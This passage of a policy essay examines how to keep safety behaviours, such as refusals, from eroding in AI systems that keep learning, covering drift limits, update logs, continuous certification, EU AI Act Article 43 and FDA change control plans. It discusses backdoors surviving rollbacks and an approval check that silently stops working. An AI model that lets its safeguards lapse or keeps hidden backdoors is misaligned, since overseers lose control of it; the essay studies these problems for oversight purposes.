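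A drift limit requires a system to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and triggers a new evaluation if it goes further. Distance between weights is an unreliable guide to forgetting. A limit on changes in test scores for named behaviours is a retention requirement. A limit on general changes in output, as in SAHOO, could catch losses that nobody thought to list, but it would also flag a lot of useful learning, so exceeding it is a better reason to investigate an update than to reject it.

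Update logs record what the system learned and when. They don't prevent losses, but investigators need them to find the cause of one, and operators need saved versions of the model to undo it. Storing those versions is affordable. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving a version every five hours would use roughly 95 terabytes a year. Logs of training data are harder to keep, since they may contain users' private conversations. They also reveal less about changes to weights than about changes to memory, because a record of which examples a model saw doesn't show what it forgot.

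The third idea is to put safety behaviour in components that never change and let only the others learn. This works well for safeguards outside the model, such as a permission check on a separate server or a stop command that cuts off the process. It is much less certain to work inside a network, where *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* found no separate region for safety. Even freezing every weight is not enough, because an agent's memory can also weaken its refusals.

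Continuous certification would replace a single approval with constant monitoring, which is the most direct response to test results that go out of date as the system changes. It is also the most expensive option because it requires so many tests, and repeated testing can itself train the system. The regulator would need secret tests, continuing access to the system and the power to halt updates. It would also need an agreed limit on how much trained behaviour the system may lose, because otherwise it could see refusals decline and have no clear point at which to act.

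The Initiative also wants evaluators to report how long their results will remain valid. For a self-modifying system, expressing this as a number of updates would be more informative than giving a date.

### When keeping a behaviour is a mistake

A protected behaviour may turn out to be wrong. Suppose a medical assistant refuses questions about drug overdoses, and its developer later learns that the refusals stop poison-control staff from getting urgent information. Correcting this would reduce the refusal rate from 99% to near zero, which the requirement forbids.

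The rule therefore needs a procedure for amending the list that requires a stated reason and approval from someone other than the developer. An amendment should change only the behaviour in question. If the developer also made the corrected system the new reference for every other behaviour, any losses so far would no longer count. If another behaviour dropped by one percentage point before each of ten such amendments, it could fall by ten points without breaking the rule. An agent that comes to disagree with a rule could propose an amendment, but it should keep following the rule until people decide.

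New laws can also make the reference version out of date. From 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not intended to produce such material if that outcome is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation gives refusal training as an example of a safeguard.

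If a reference version refused only 20% of such requests, a later version that also refused 20% would pass a test that measured only retention, but it could still be unlawful. For a new rule, the requirement must set a minimum score, because the old version's performance isn't worth retaining. The regulation also ties adequacy to "state-of-the-art measures", so the minimum may rise as safeguards improve.

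A third difficulty arises when the behaviour stays the same but circumstances change. An agent might be required to email a manager for approval before it makes a payment. If the manager leaves and the company sets the old address to reply automatically with "Approved, thank you", the agent still asks and waits for an answer every time, so it meets the requirement, but nobody is checking the payments. A better requirement would protect the purpose, which is that an authorised person decides on each payment. That is harder to test, because the evaluator has to vary the agent's surroundings as well as the request.

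Finally, protecting a system's behaviour can preserve faults that nobody has found. If the reference version contains a backdoor, restoring that version after a failed update also restores the backdoor. A training method that keeps the new model's answers close to the old one's may keep faults along with safeguards, and a general drift limit would count the removal of a backdoor as drift. A list of named behaviours is less likely to preserve hidden faults, because the developer can change everything else.

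This last objection is weaker than it may seem, because it assumes that hidden faults would disappear if developers let the system change freely. An unprotected system may lose its refusals and still keep the backdoor.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems partly according to their use. Its strictest rules, short of a ban, apply to high-risk systems, which include some systems for evaluating employees. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Centre on Regulation in Europe, 2026) considers this case. A coding agent does not become high-risk just because it keeps learning.

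A high-risk system has to go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that continues to learn, however, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The page does not yet include the 2026 amendments, but the amending regulation's introduction describes no change to this rule.

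*Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act on the European Commission's website, treats a system as new after any change that may affect its compliance, such as a change of operating system. It exempts changes from automatic learning only if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them.

These provisions require prior assessment of changes but do not require retention. Article 43 sets no limit on how far a score may fall below that of the first approved version. A provider could include such a limit among its predetermined changes, but the article doesn't require it to. The system must keep meeting the Act's requirements, but these are a minimum standard, so a system that started well above them could lose a good deal of performance and still comply.

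Article 43's exemption for predetermined changes should not cover accidental forgetting, because a provider can hardly have predetermined a loss it did not foresee. If the loss affected compliance, the provider would need a new assessment, but it would first have to notice the loss. The rule therefore depends on testing that Article 43 does not specify.

Providers also carry out this assessment themselves for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Biometric systems may need an assessment by an outside body, depending on which technical standards the provider has applied.

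The European Union has postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU also postponed the requirements that an assessment under Article 43 has to check, but not Article 43 itself.

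Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation's explanation of this exemption does not specify whether a system's own learning can count as a design change. If it can't, a system released in November 2027 might keep updating itself for years without a conformity assessment.

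### What American medical device rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure, though only for medical devices. Manufacturers normally need its permission before they make a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets them submit a predetermined change control plan instead. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again.

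According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The 2024 edition recommends that the manufacturer set acceptance criteria for each change in advance, and that each change aim to maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer should never use the test data in training, and should generally collect it from different sites. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests limits on what the software may change.

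This is closer to a retention requirement than the European rule is. A manufacturer could write the formula into its plan, with the authorised device as θ_0 and a limit for each function. An update that exceeded a limit would fall outside the plan, and the manufacturer would need new permission to use it. Changing the plan generally requires a new review too, which serves the same purpose as an amendment procedure.

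The FDA also has a partly fixed reference version. Under 510(k), one common route to market, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under that plan. An updated version can become the new point of comparison only after the FDA clears it in a later application. But this rule applies to new applications, not to each update under a plan, so it wouldn't stop gradual losses unless the plan's own criteria did.

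The law requires manufacturers to get prior permission, either for a change or for the plan that covers it. Manufacturers choose whether to submit a plan, and the guidance is not binding. The FDA does not require every device to retain named behaviours, but the law allows it to set performance requirements for changes under a plan, so it could demand retention in a particular case.

When the FDA issued the 2024 edition, there was little experience with devices that learn continuously. Healthcare Dive reports that FDA official Jessica Paulsen said that November the agency had authorised change control plans but not yet any adaptive AI device.
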